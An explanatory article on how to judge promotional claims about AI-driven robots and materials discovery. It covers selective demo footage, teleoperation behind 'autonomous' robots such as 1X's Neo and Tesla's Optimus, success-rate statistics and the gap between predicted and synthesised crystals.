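# Promotional claims and measured results for AI in robotics and materials discovery

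## The kinds of claim and the systems they describe

Robotics and materials discovery apply artificial intelligence (AI), which works mostly on text, images and code, to the physical world. In robotics, companies build machines meant to do household or factory work. In materials discovery, laboratories use AI to look for new crystals that might improve batteries, solar panels or computer chips, and sometimes to run the experiments. Announcements in these fields may describe work that machines already do for paying customers, something that happened once on camera, or a compound that exists only as a calculation. The wording can be much the same, so readers need to know what kind of system an announcement describes and what kind of claim it makes.

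### Three kinds of system

Most industrial robots either follow a fixed sequence of movements, such as welding the same joint thousands of times on a car line, or are steered by a person. Most robots in recent announcements instead use a learned robot policy, a program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. Today the policy is usually a neural network trained on recorded examples. A few times a second, the network takes in camera images, an instruction in words and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short series of movements. The best-known type is the vision-language-action model, a name Google DeepMind introduced with RT-2 in 2023. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot movements, so that general knowledge of what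 a sock or a mug is carries over to handling one. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also requires the model to generate the control commands itself. This excludes robots whose language model only chooses from a set of ready-made skills, although the two kinds of robot can look alike on video.

Programs that propose crystals work only with data and never handle a physical substance. A crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern, and the pattern matters as much as the ingredients. For example, diamond and graphite, used in pencils, are both pure carbon. *Generative models for crystalline materials* (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes programs that screen from programs that generate. A screening program estimates the properties of each structure in a long list of candidates, above all whether it would hold together,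 and keeps the best. A generative program starts from the wanted properties and produces a new structure directly. The attraction is speed, since a conventional physics simulation of a single crystal often takes days, as Dairaghi reports in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. The output is a data file with the dimensions of the repeating unit and the position of each atom in it. Such files are easy to produce in large numbers. Alexandria, a database of computed structures, has more than five million entries, while the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, most of whose crystals have been verified by experiment, has about 320,000.

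A self-driving laboratory both chooses experiments and carries them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the cycle: software represents what is known so far, selects the next experiment and translates it into a protocol; automated equipment carries out the protocol; the software then analyses the data, updates its model and starts again. This feedback distinguishes it from what *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) calls a "robotic laboratory", where equipment repeats predefined operations. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) exclude both a scripted machine that dispenses liquids, because it does not adapt, and an algorithm that picks experiments for a person to perform, because it has no body. A well-known example of the full combination is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley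 National Laboratory in California, where software chooses target compounds and recipes, a robot arm weighs, mixes and heats the ingredients, and an X-ray instrument identifies the product. Some newer laboratories use a language model for planning, but according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), reliable schedulers, calibrated instruments and error-handling routines still supply much of their autonomy.

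### Four kinds of statement

Announcements about these systems mix four kinds of claim: demonstrations, measured results, deployments and forecasts. A demonstration shows, live or on film, that a system did something at least once under conditions its maker chose. A measured result is an outcome reported with the task, the conditions, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success. A deployment is use at a real site, either as a limited trial (a pilot) or as paid work to the site's normal standard (a production deployment). A forecast is a claim about what a system will do later.

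One episode shows how much the first two can differ. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 tasks that most eight-year-olds would find trivial, such as opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a sock inside out. Three and a half months later the startup Physical Intelligence showed its robot doing ten of them, which Holson called "wild". Understanding AI (2026) reports a measured success rate of 52%, with almost every task taking four to ten times as long as a person needs. Both accounts are accurate, and the demonstration was a real advance, but someone who had seen only the videos could easily have thought the ten tasks were solved.

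A measured result for one task does not establish how well a robot performs another. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than the human world record; the best time a year earlier had been over 20 seconds. This is a remarkable result for running, but most paid physical work consists of handling objects, which, unlike a running track, shift, bend and slip when a robot touches them.

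Forecasts have a poor record in the neighbouring field of self-driving cars. Ford said in 2016 that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. A decade after that promise, the robotaxi company Waymo carries passengers in 11 cities, which is a substantial deployment but still far short of what the industry predicted. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks such errors come from confusing different time scales. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* separates the time research takes to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, the much shorter time in which hype builds, the time needed for deployment at scale, and the decades before a technology reshapes an economy. By "solid" he means that the demonstration works repeatedly, a stricter standard than most filmed demonstrations meet. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich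 in 1987.

### What one sentence leaves open

A company's claim that "our robot folds laundry" would be true even if the robot had folded only one towel in the company's office, on the thirtieth attempt, after an employee had smoothed the towel flat. A reader may instead picture a machine that takes a mixed heap from the dryer in any home and leaves a neat stack. The claim leaves out which items the robot folds, in whose home, over how many attempts, how fast and with whose help, and who decides whether a shirt counts as folded.

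Results vary widely even among robots that do fold laundry. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed robot capabilities in early 2026, gives Physical Intelligence's success rates as 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Shirts had to be buttoned already. Folding a towel took about five times as long as it takes a person, and folding an inside-out T-shirt took about twenty times as long. However, one of the company's models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to it.

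Another company, DYNA Robotics, ran a robot for 24 hours without human intervention. It folded more than 850 napkins at about 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate, or roughly five failures. Either company could truthfully publish the invented sentence. DYNA's evidence would be useful to a commercial laundry that folds only towels and napkins, but a family would learn very little from it about how well the robot folds jeans.

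### Small substitutions

When a claim overstates a result, it is usually because someone has replaced a word that the evidence supports with a stronger one. This can happen without anyone lying. The company or a headline writer may choose the stronger word, or viewers may assume it on their own.

Promotional claims can present a single success as reliable performance. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) warns that a video may show the only success in a hundred attempts. Editing can also make a robot look faster and steadier than it is. Other claims present a robot as working alone when it had help, most strikingly when it depends on teleoperation, which is remote control by a person.

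Some claims treat what a robot did in one setting as evidence that it can do the same anywhere. In *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, the roboticist Sergey Levine says that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any setting is much harder than doing one backflip on a stage, and that only large-scale quantitative evaluation in real environments measures what a robot can do. The conditions a robot can handle may be very narrow. At a pharmaceutical warehouse in China in May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot take boxes from shelves at about 40 seconds each. The robot's maker had to train it on each new product the warehouse stocked, though the company said this took only five minutes. Epoch AI advises readers to assume that a robot can't handle new objects or places unless someone has explicitly shown that it can.

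In materials research, the usual error is to describe predicted materials as if they had been made. In a 2023 study, a Google program identified 2.2 million new crystals. Basita Das, a materials scientist whom Dairaghi interviewed, would not call that discovery, because she uses the word only when someone has worked out how to make a substance, made it and validated it. Hippalgaonkar, in the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), likewise separates proposals that are stable according to calculations from those that a chemist could feasibly create. The company Discovered Materials uses its *Material Discovery Bench* to test how well language models find materials for computer chips. All seven models tested produced new materials by computation, up to four per run on average, but only one material from one model had a plausible synthesis route. The leaderboard puts both counts under the heading "Materials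 Discovered".

Making a compound does not show that it is new or useful. The A-Lab's team reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists objected that some had been made before, and the team replied that by "new" it meant absent from its databases. Critics also doubted whether the laboratory had identified all its products correctly, and a correction published in January 2026 reduced the number to 36. X-ray identification cannot determine whether any of the 36 is useful.

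### Why physical results are slow to check

Most of these questions are easy to answer for software. A developer can run a program thousands of times overnight and undo whatever goes wrong, and anyone with a browser can try a chatbot and judge it. Newman points out that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that outsiders can try, which is why people rely on videos.

Physical attempts use up time and material. Physical Intelligence needed 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to train its robot on the sock, and it used a large number of oranges for a peeling task. The problem is worse in laboratories, because an experiment consumes its sample and often can't be reversed. Mistakes can also do damage. A legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) advises against full autonomy at national research facilities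 that many teams share, because failures there cost too much and experiments differ too much between users.

Some faults appear only after long use, so a short trial would miss them. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots for warehouses and factories, found that a few machines that had been in the field a long time had begun to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had flexed a little with every step, and after thousands of steps, crouching would pull a cable loose. In the laboratory, feedback is late and noisy, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*. An odd reading may come from the sample, from an instrument that has drifted or from the measurement itself, so a robot arm can finish every step of a procedure and still produce an experiment that supports no conclusion. Xu and colleagues therefore want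 laboratories to count completed actions, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately.

### Where claims have held up

The gap between claim and result varies by task, and for some tasks it has closed. Epoch AI classes warehouse picking of varied items as a production deployment, and roboticists it interviewed put its reliability above 99%. Robots also inspect underwater pipes commercially and deliver restaurant food to paying customers in a few cities. DYNA's machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Assembling flat-pack furniture, by contrast, was still at an early research stage. In the closest attempt, the robot positioned planks of a single type while a person drove the screws. The surroundings explain much of the difference, since a company can design a warehouse around its robot. Tasks also differ in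 the precision they require. A robot can safely be ten centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

Sceptics have also revised their views. Holson told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks at least six, because he had not expected even a demonstration of useful work in a human space so soon. Careful reviews also go out of date quickly. In early 2026, Epoch AI described transfer as rarely shown. In August, the startup Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after one example from a person, and Skild AI soon announced the same from a single video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. Both companies were describing their own systems, and the laundry questions apply to them too.

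## What a demonstration shows

A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task, but not how often it would succeed. Estimating the success rate requires counting the failures too.

Suppose a robot folds a shirt correctly one time in five. If each attempt is independent, the chance that it fails twenty times in a row is 0.8^20, or about 0.012. A company that films twenty attempts therefore has about a 99% chance of getting at least one good take. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten would almost certainly produce one too, so viewers who see only the best take can't tell which robot is more reliable.

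If the company had instead filmed a single attempt and promised to publish it whatever happened, a success would have been 4.5 times as likely with the better robot (0.9 against 0.2). Viewers would then have learned something about the robot's success rate.

### One film shoot, run by run

Boston Dynamics has been unusually open about how it makes its videos. In August 2021 it released a video of two of its Atlas humanoids running, jumping and doing backflips on an obstacle course. Hackaday (2021) remarked that most robot videos leave out the many failures, but this one came with almost six minutes of behind-the-scenes film. According to Boston Dynamics, Atlas succeeded at the hardest move, a vault over a balance beam, about half the time during filming.

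A companion post from Boston Dynamics describes the shoot. Twice in the first four runs, a robot fell at the vault. On the fifth, a hydraulic hose burst in one robot's leg and the robot collapsed. Technicians replaced the hose, engineers adjusted the code between runs, and the final video used a later, nearly perfect run. Real takes are therefore not quite independent, because the team learns from each failure.

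The routine lasted almost 90 seconds, and the leader of the controls team pointed out that every move in it had a small chance of going wrong. If a routine has ten moves and each works 95% of the time, the whole routine works only about 60% of the time. Digital Trends' *Boston Dynamics shows off Atlas robot doing parkour in new video* reported that the company gave a success rate of about 80% for an earlier gymnastics video. That means roughly one failure in five performances, which viewers could not have worked out from the video.

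### What viewers can't see

Editors can change the speed of a video as well as choose the take. Epoch AI found that companies often speed up their videos of robots tidying bedrooms, by up to ten times. Skild AI varied the speed within its video of a robot putting earphones into their case, so Epoch AI could estimate only that the robot was at least three times slower than a person. Holson joked in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that getting robot companies to obey his rule against sped-up video was "level impossible", and he dropped the rule when he set a second list of tasks in January 2026.

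The setting may also suit the robot in ways viewers don't notice. In one film that Epoch AI examined, a robot turned a key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its makers had trained it on that lock. In the furniture-assembly film, the last plank had purpose-built handles. A robot trained in one setting may fail after a change that viewers wouldn't expect to matter. According to Understanding AI, a change in lighting could make some past demonstrations fail.

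Some performances are scripted. In the dance videos that Boston Dynamics made before 2021, Atlas constantly adjusted its balance but did not sense or react to its surroundings. On the obstacle course, it chose from a stock of movements according to what its sensors detected. This was a substantial technical advance, but Hackaday noted that such advances are hard to recognise on video because a dancing robot looks equally capable whether or not it perceives the room. Viewers also cannot always tell whether a person off camera is steering the robot.

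Even a complete and honest video can leave it unclear how well a robot did the task. Several of Holson's readers complained that robots in cleaning videos waved a sponge around without cleaning much, so his second list includes wiping up a large ketchup spill and leaving no residue on the counter.

### Mistaking one skill for many

An adult who can do a backflip can also climb stairs and pick up a glass of water, because nearly everyone has practised ordinary movements since infancy. People are used to judging one another's abilities this way, but the same inference is unreliable for a robot, which may have learned only the backflip.

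Human-looking robots make the mistake especially tempting. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Rodney Brooks said in Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* that seeing a robot do one thing "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence" as a person. This is an expert's opinion, not an experimental result. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, similarly told Understanding AI that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive. He said that picking up a Coke can turns out to be very difficult.

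Much of what people find hard is easy for machines, and vice versa. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes it partly to evolution, which adapted human minds to handling objects long before anyone did calculus. People handle objects so easily that they can't explain how. They also have no reason to write it down, so a network trained on web text learns little about how hard to press a sponge against a greasy pan.

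### Dancing and running

In February 2026, humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed a martial arts routine with human dancers at the Spring Festival Gala in Beijing. The routine included spins, jumps and backflips. A year earlier, robots at the same event had walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs. Understanding AI says that nobody was steering the robots in 2026 and considers the routine massive progress in hardware and training.

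A dance routine, like a sprint, is poor evidence that a robot can handle objects. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, explained that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything", so a dancing robot mainly has to predict how its own body will move.

The sprint at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August is better evidence than a promotional film because it was public and timed over a fixed distance. The 8.86-second record lasted one day, until another robot of the same model, Tiangong Ultra, ran the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds on August 26, as AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reported. Several runners, including the winner, then crashed into a padded barrier beyond the finish line. Some gave off sparks, and staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of them away on stretchers. The time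 covers only the run to the finish line, so a robot can hold the record without being able to stop safely. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told AP that real progress would mean humanoids working autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories.

About half the events at the Games, including bricklaying, sorting books and picking up beans with tweezers, had no counterpart in human athletics. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, considers these events the true test of usefulness. In the hotel contest, robots had 30 minutes to move luggage, restock rooms, clear used linen and make beds, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Make Beds, Move Luggage in China’s Latest Work Test* (2026). Such contests expose failures that a company would cut from its own videos. At the 2025 Games, the winner of a cleaning contest tidied a staged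 hotel room in under nine minutes, but Quartz's *China’s robot Olympics just ended* also describes robots that froze mid-task until technicians stepped in.

### The Humanoid Olympics

Holson found the first Games disappointing because people want robots to do chores. He responded with a list of 15 tasks, which he called the Humanoid Olympics and chose to expose the limits of the usual training method. In this method, a person steers a robot through a short activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025), Holson wrote that robots trained this way had no sense of touch, could do little with their fingers except open and close them, and were accurate to perhaps one to three centimetres. That is enough to fold a towel, but he thought it would not be enough to spread peanut butter or use a key.

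Holson's rules addressed several problems with robot videos. Entrants had to submit an uncut video at normal speed, showing a general-purpose robot that worked autonomously and took no more than ten times as long as he had. They did not have to report how many attempts the robot had needed, so they could still submit its best take.

When Physical Intelligence showed its robot doing ten of the tasks in December 2025, it also gave the average success rate, which was 52%. Counting failed attempts, the robot got through 72% of a task on average. The company said that it had not done everything possible to raise the success rate. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time would produce a good take within four attempts about 95% of the time, so a success would be easy to film, but an owner would see the same robot fail nearly half the time.

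Most tasks, including the sock, took under nine hours of training recordings each, but the company started from a model that it had already trained on many other robot tasks. When it trained an ordinary vision-language model without that background on the same recordings, the model completed none of the tasks and got through only 9% of a task on average. The nine-hour figure therefore applies to adding a chore to a model that already has wide experience of robot movement, not to teaching a robot from nothing.

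Some of the conditions differed from Holson's. He had asked for someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand, but the robot picked its key up from a table. It broke the rules by peeling an orange with a metal tool, so the company did not count that task, which is why Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* gives the total as 11. The robot could not attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

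In January 2026 Holson still listed the shirt, the orange without a tool and the stricter version of the key task as unclaimed. In April a robot from the Chinese company Star Motion Era peeled an orange without tools, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives the time as 1 minute 47 seconds, about a minute faster than Physical Intelligence's robot took with a tool. It also says that the company taught its robot the sock task with 120 examples, compared with Physical Intelligence's 176. It gives no success rates, so it is unknown how reliably the robot can repeat this first success with the orange.

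Holson's second list, which includes making a bed, hammering in a nail and catching a thrown egg, has gone unsolved for longer. More than seven months after he published it, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the tasks.

### When one success is strong evidence

If a company films many attempts and shows only the best one, the video is almost worthless as evidence of how often the robot succeeds, but it still proves that the task is possible. If the robot had no chance of success, the company could film a thousand attempts and still have no success to show. One genuine success therefore refutes the claim that current methods can't do a task, and it should shift expert opinion more when experts were more confident in that claim.

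Physical Intelligence's films changed Holson's mind. He had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. He had also believed that a robot needed to sense force to spread peanut butter, and needed a hand with many fingers to turn a sock inside out. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, in a passage that Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes. The robot had only cameras and simple pincers. Holson explained to Scientific American that a camera close to the fingers lets the robot judge force by eye, such as by how far the knife squashes the bread. The 52% success rate does not undermine this finding, so other developers may be able to do without expensive and delicate touch sensors.

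Sceptics can overlook evidence from demonstrations. Roberts wrote after the 2026 Games that sending people to the Moon is more straightforward than building a humanoid that can reliably load and unload a dishwasher. Epoch AI had already described a film in which a humanoid from the American company Figure loads and unloads one, adds detergent and starts the wash, although it handles only larger items and no forks or knives. The film is compatible with Roberts's claim, because he said "reliably", but it shows that a humanoid can already do the basic task. The remaining problem is to make the robot dependable and extend its range.

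Some demonstrations also provide evidence about reliability, and longer ones provide much more. The robot that folds one shirt in five would fold five in a row about once in 3,000 uncut takes, so a company that filmed twenty takes would have less than a 1% chance of a usable film. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten would manage it on 59% of takes. Figure has released an hour-long uncut film of a humanoid sorting packages. The company claimed 95% accuracy, and viewers could watch the robot struggle and recover as it worked at about a quarter of an average worker's speed.

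A demonstration is also stronger evidence when someone other than the maker controls part of it. Physical Intelligence stressed that it had not selected the Olympic tasks, so it could not have built the list around its robot's strengths. At the 2026 Games, a humanoid played tennis against a person, who was free to hit unpredictable shots. At a trade show in March, a robot from the startup Generalist impressed roboticists by putting a phone into its box and taking it out again, largely because the company said it had not trained the robot in that hall.

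## Autonomy and remote operation

A video can show a robot completing a task without showing whether a person was controlling it. Autonomy means that software is in control, but there are degrees of autonomy, and companies use the word for several of them.

### Degrees of human control

Under full remote control, a person controls every movement. The operator typically wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, and the robot's arms follow hand-held controllers. With more automation, the person only chooses the goals. The operator might mark a cup on a screen, and the software would plan how to reach and grip it.

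A robot can also work by itself with a person on call, who steps in when it gets stuck. A robot without human help has to recover from its own mistakes or leave the task unfinished. A company might call either robot autonomous, although only the first needs paid staff standing by.

A robot that works without an operator is not necessarily skilled. A welding robot that repeats a fixed sequence needs no operator, and Atlas needed none when it danced without sensing the room.

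Three measures of how much help a robot needs are the number of interventions per hour or per task, the share of working time under human control, and the number of robots one operator can look after. Any of these can be misleading when used alone.

Suppose a robot takes ten minutes to clear a table, and a person has to steer it for one of those minutes to pick up the glasses. Its maker can call it 90% autonomous because software is in control 90% of the time, but it needs an intervention every ten minutes and never clears a table without help. A second robot works at the same speed and clears nine tables out of ten alone, while a person steers it through the whole of the tenth. It is also 90% autonomous by time, but it needs only one intervention every 100 minutes.

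In principle, one operator could look after ten robots of either kind, but only if no two needed help at the same time. If each robot needs help a tenth of the time, at random moments, two or more of the ten will need it at once about 26% of the time, and at least one will have to wait. With five robots per operator, this happens about 8% of the time, but the labour cost per robot doubles.

A robot's reported success rate also depends on how the company counts attempts in which a person intervenes. Figure reported in September 2026 that its newest model succeeded on 56% of attempts in 30 homes the robot had never seen. According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), Figure stops any attempt in which a person has to step in for safety and counts it as a failure. A company that counted attempts completed with human help as successes would report a higher rate for the same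 robot.

The length of a trial also limits what it can show. DYNA's napkin-folding robot ran for 24 hours without an intervention. A robot that needed help once every eight hours on average would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The run is good evidence that DYNA's robot needs help less often than that when folding napkins, but it can't show that the robot never needs help.

### Tesla's bartenders and Musk's remark

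In October 2024, several of Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at the launch of the company's Cybercab. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and that the robots would walk among them. They did, but this did not show whether the robots were acting autonomously. Understanding AI described it as "pretty clear" that people were controlling them remotely, and inferred that Tesla hired operators because the robot's hardware was good enough to tend a bar but its software was not. The event was therefore evidence of progress in hardware, but guests could easily have mistaken the operators' judgement for the robots' own.

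Musk later made the same criticism of other companies. On a July 22, 2026 earnings call, he said the impressive robot demonstrations people had seen online were "pre-programmed or remote controlled", according to PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026). He added that no humanoid could yet do "generalized tasks" and that Optimus would be the first. He was promoting his own product, and has since moved its customer deliveries to late 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026).

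Musk's remark is too sweeping as a statement about all robot videos. Physical Intelligence's robot did its Olympic chores with a learned policy, though it was not a humanoid. Figure says that several of its humanoid videos show autonomous work. Musk's point about generality is better supported, since Understanding AI also concludes that no robot yet has a human worker's ability to switch between tasks and learn on the job.

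Viewers often cannot check whether a robot in a promotional video is autonomous. On October 28, 2026, Token Runner, a small outlet, looked at ten videos from six robot makers to see whether the video or the maker's page stated that the robot was autonomous. Three did, all from Figure, and a fourth was partly labelled. Five, from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH, did not state whether the robot was autonomous, and the outlet could not check the last, from 1X. None stated when a person was steering. Ten videos are a small sample, and a missing label doesn't prove remote control. Unitree had labelled another video "Fully Autonomous" a few weeks earlier, so makers can easily provide this information.

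### Neo, a home robot with operators included

The Californian company 1X has made remote operation part of its product. It opened orders for Neo, a soft-bodied humanoid for the home, on October 28, 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. In the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company promised that Neo would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. Owners could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it did not know.

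The Wall Street Journal published a test of Neo the same day. The robot fetched water from the fridge and loaded a dishwasher, but it did nothing autonomously. According to Token Runner, a voice identified itself to the reporter as a remote operator in another room of the building. 1X's launch film labelled two scenes as autonomous, in which Neo answered the door and put away dishes. The labels let viewers distinguish what Neo could already do alone from what it could do only with a person's help. When the reviewer Marques Brownlee discussed the film, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replied that every action it presented as AI was "100% autonomous".

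It is much less clear how much Neo will do alone in customers' homes. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Børnich told the Journal Neo would do most things autonomously when it shipped, though the quality would vary at first. But The Jerusalem Post reports that he admitted remote operators would do most of the work in the initial stage. Fortune (2026) wrote in February that Neo still needed a lot of human help, and that an owner who wanted it to vacuum or clean the bathroom would have to give a 1X employee remote access. Later in the run-up to launch, OODA Loop noted that 1X had not specified which functions would work without people.

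1X's wording is consistent with both accounts. In November 2026, the company stated on its product page, *NEO*, that Neo "works autonomously by default" and that an Expert can "remotely supervise" complex tasks. In the Journal's test, the operator controlled the robot's movements, though a buyer might take "supervise" to mean only watching it work. The page doesn't give the share of chores that need an Expert or the length of each session, which would be far more informative to buyers.

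Customers have also had to wait. 1X reported in *NEO Factory* (2026), published on April 30, that it had taken 10,000 orders within five days of the launch. The first robots produced were going mainly to its own staff, for development and home testing. 1X still promised to start customer deliveries in 2026, but said some buyers would have to wait longer. Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026), published on November 3, still described Neo as "upcoming". According to Understanding AI, families with young children will not be able to join this year's home testing.

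### The case for a person at the controls

One good reason to control a robot remotely is to test its hardware separately from its software. In 2025, researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system called TWIST, in which a humanoid copies the movements of an operator's whole body. They found that the motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, especially when the robot crouched. Better software might have made the robot crouch less, but the motors would still have limited how long it could work.

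A failure under remote control is harder to interpret. In the Journal's test, Neo struggled with basic tasks even though a person was controlling it. Road to VR attributes some of this to the headset and controllers, which gave the operator no sense of touch. The robot's hands may be capable of more than the test showed.

Remote control also produces training data. 1X intends to learn from its Experts' sessions, much as Physical Intelligence did from its sock recordings. Data from customers' homes could be especially useful, because owners will call for an Expert when Neo meets a chore it can't do. A company that waited for full autonomy before sending out its robots would have to guess which chores those were.

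Remote operation might be a good business in itself. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, Steve Crowe (2025), an editor at The Robot Report, doubts that humanoids will do household chores by themselves any time soon. He points out that no company has shown a robot doing laundry, from emptying the pockets to putting the clothes away. He therefore urges 1X to sell Neo as a way for people to work remotely. Operators could clean homes and hotels or help in eldercare facilities from miles away, and the company would earn money long before its software was ready. The chief executive of Zeroth, another robot company, argues that remote operation in the home will be necessary for safety.

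None of this requires a company to hide the operator, and Crowe wants 1X to be open about when a person is in control. Although someone who only wants a clean kitchen may not mind who steers the robot, disclosure matters a great deal to anyone judging the technology. A software skill can be copied to thousands of robots, but an operator's skill is available only while the operator is working. Viewers who don't know about the operator will overestimate the software, and failing to tell them may also raise questions under consumer-protection law.

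### A worker inside the customer's home

An operator has to see the home to work in it, and the robot's cameras may show letters, medicines, computer screens and the people who live there. Unlike a visiting cleaner, a remote operator sees these things through a system that can also record them, and 1X wants the data for training. Børnich told the Journal that anyone buying Neo in 2026 would have to accept this "social contract". He said that owners who shared more data would get a more useful robot.

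1X has promised some protections. Owners decide in an app when an operator may take over and which tasks to allow, according to The Jerusalem Post. They can also declare parts of the home off limits, and the system can blur people in the operator's view. These measures give owners real control, but blurring a person does not hide a bank statement on the kitchen table, and a robot can't clean a room that is off limits. Børnich also acknowledged that a security breach is always possible. An intruder could then see into the home and perhaps move the 30-kilogram robot.

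Customers may accept the risk anyway. Kyle Vogt, who co-founded the self-driving car company Cruise and now runs a home-robot startup, has pointed out that Airbnb and Uber raised privacy concerns from the start and still became mainstream. But those services were convenient and cheap, and a robot that depends on operators may not be.

If an operator costs $20 an hour, Neo's $499 monthly fee would pay for about 25 hours of one-to-one steering, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot. If each robot needed an operator only a tenth of the time, the same money could in principle support 250 hours of work a month. A company that needs one operator per robot is running a remote cleaning service, and its wage bill will grow with every customer. It saves on travel and can hire where wages are lower, but steering through a headset is slow. If a remote operator takes twice as long as a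 cleaner in the room, the operator must cost less than half as much per hour for the company to save on labour, and it still has to pay for the robot.

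## How often and for how long robots succeed

A robot that rarely calls for an operator may still fold badly, work slowly or break down. Three measures cover these problems. The success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated standard. Throughput is how much work a robot finishes in a given time, such as packages per hour. Mean time between failures is the total working time divided by the number of failures. It means little unless "failure" is defined, since the word could refer to a bad fold, a jam that needs a person, or a broken motor.

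A success rate can mislead if the robot's speed is not also given. In DYNA's 24-hour run, which the company announced in April 2025, the robot had to pick napkins off a pile one at a time, fold each one four times and drop it into a bin (Pierce, 2025, *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*). It folded more than 850, or one about every 100 seconds. Its success rate was 99.4%, so it spoiled a napkin roughly every five hours. Figure's humanoid worked much faster in an hour-long film, also from 2025. Figure's *Scaling Helix* reports that the robot took 4.05 seconds per package and turned the shipping label the right way for the scanner about 95% of the time. It therefore made a mistake about every 80 seconds, although its success rate was less than five points below that of DYNA's robot.

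DYNA's robot worked at 60% of human speed but ran without stopping for 24 hours, doing what a person would do in about 14 hours. heise online reports that DYNA's robots run for up to 16 hours a day at customers' sites. At the same relative speed, a robot would do slightly more than one person's shift of work in 16 hours.

The standard for success matters just as much, because a robot can complete a task without doing it well enough for a customer. In August 2026, DYNA Robotics (2026) compared its new model, DYNA-2, with the older DYNA-1. Both completed the task 99.9% of the time, but DYNA-2's work passed a customer-quality check 1.55 times as often. Since no pass rate can exceed 100%, DYNA-1's was at most 65%. At a customer's site where the company had trained neither model, 87% of DYNA-2's work passed, compared with 46% of DYNA-1's.

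### How many attempts are enough

At the customary 95% confidence level, twelve successes in twelve attempts show only that a robot's true success rate is above about 78%. A robot with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.78^12 is about 0.05.

By the same reasoning, after *n* attempts without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. Showing a success rate of 99% takes about 300 straight successes, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. A robot that handles a package every three seconds could make 3,000 attempts in two and a half hours. At DYNA's pace, 3,000 napkins would take three and a half days. A robot that needs half an hour to clean a kitchen would have to work around the clock for two months, not counting the time needed to dirty the kitchen again between attempts.

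Published robot evaluations usually have fewer than 15 trials per task, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026). If a robot succeeds in 12 of 15 trials, the reported success rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from about 52% to 96%. A robot that scored 60% on the same test might be just as good. Cost is the main obstacle to running more trials, and *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) also gives it as the reason for small samples.

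In a more careful test at the Toyota Research Institute, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) examined whether a robot learns a task better if its policy has first trained on hundreds of other tasks. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* reports more than 47,000 trials in simulation and 1,800 on real robots, with 50 real-robot trials for each combination of task, policy and test condition.

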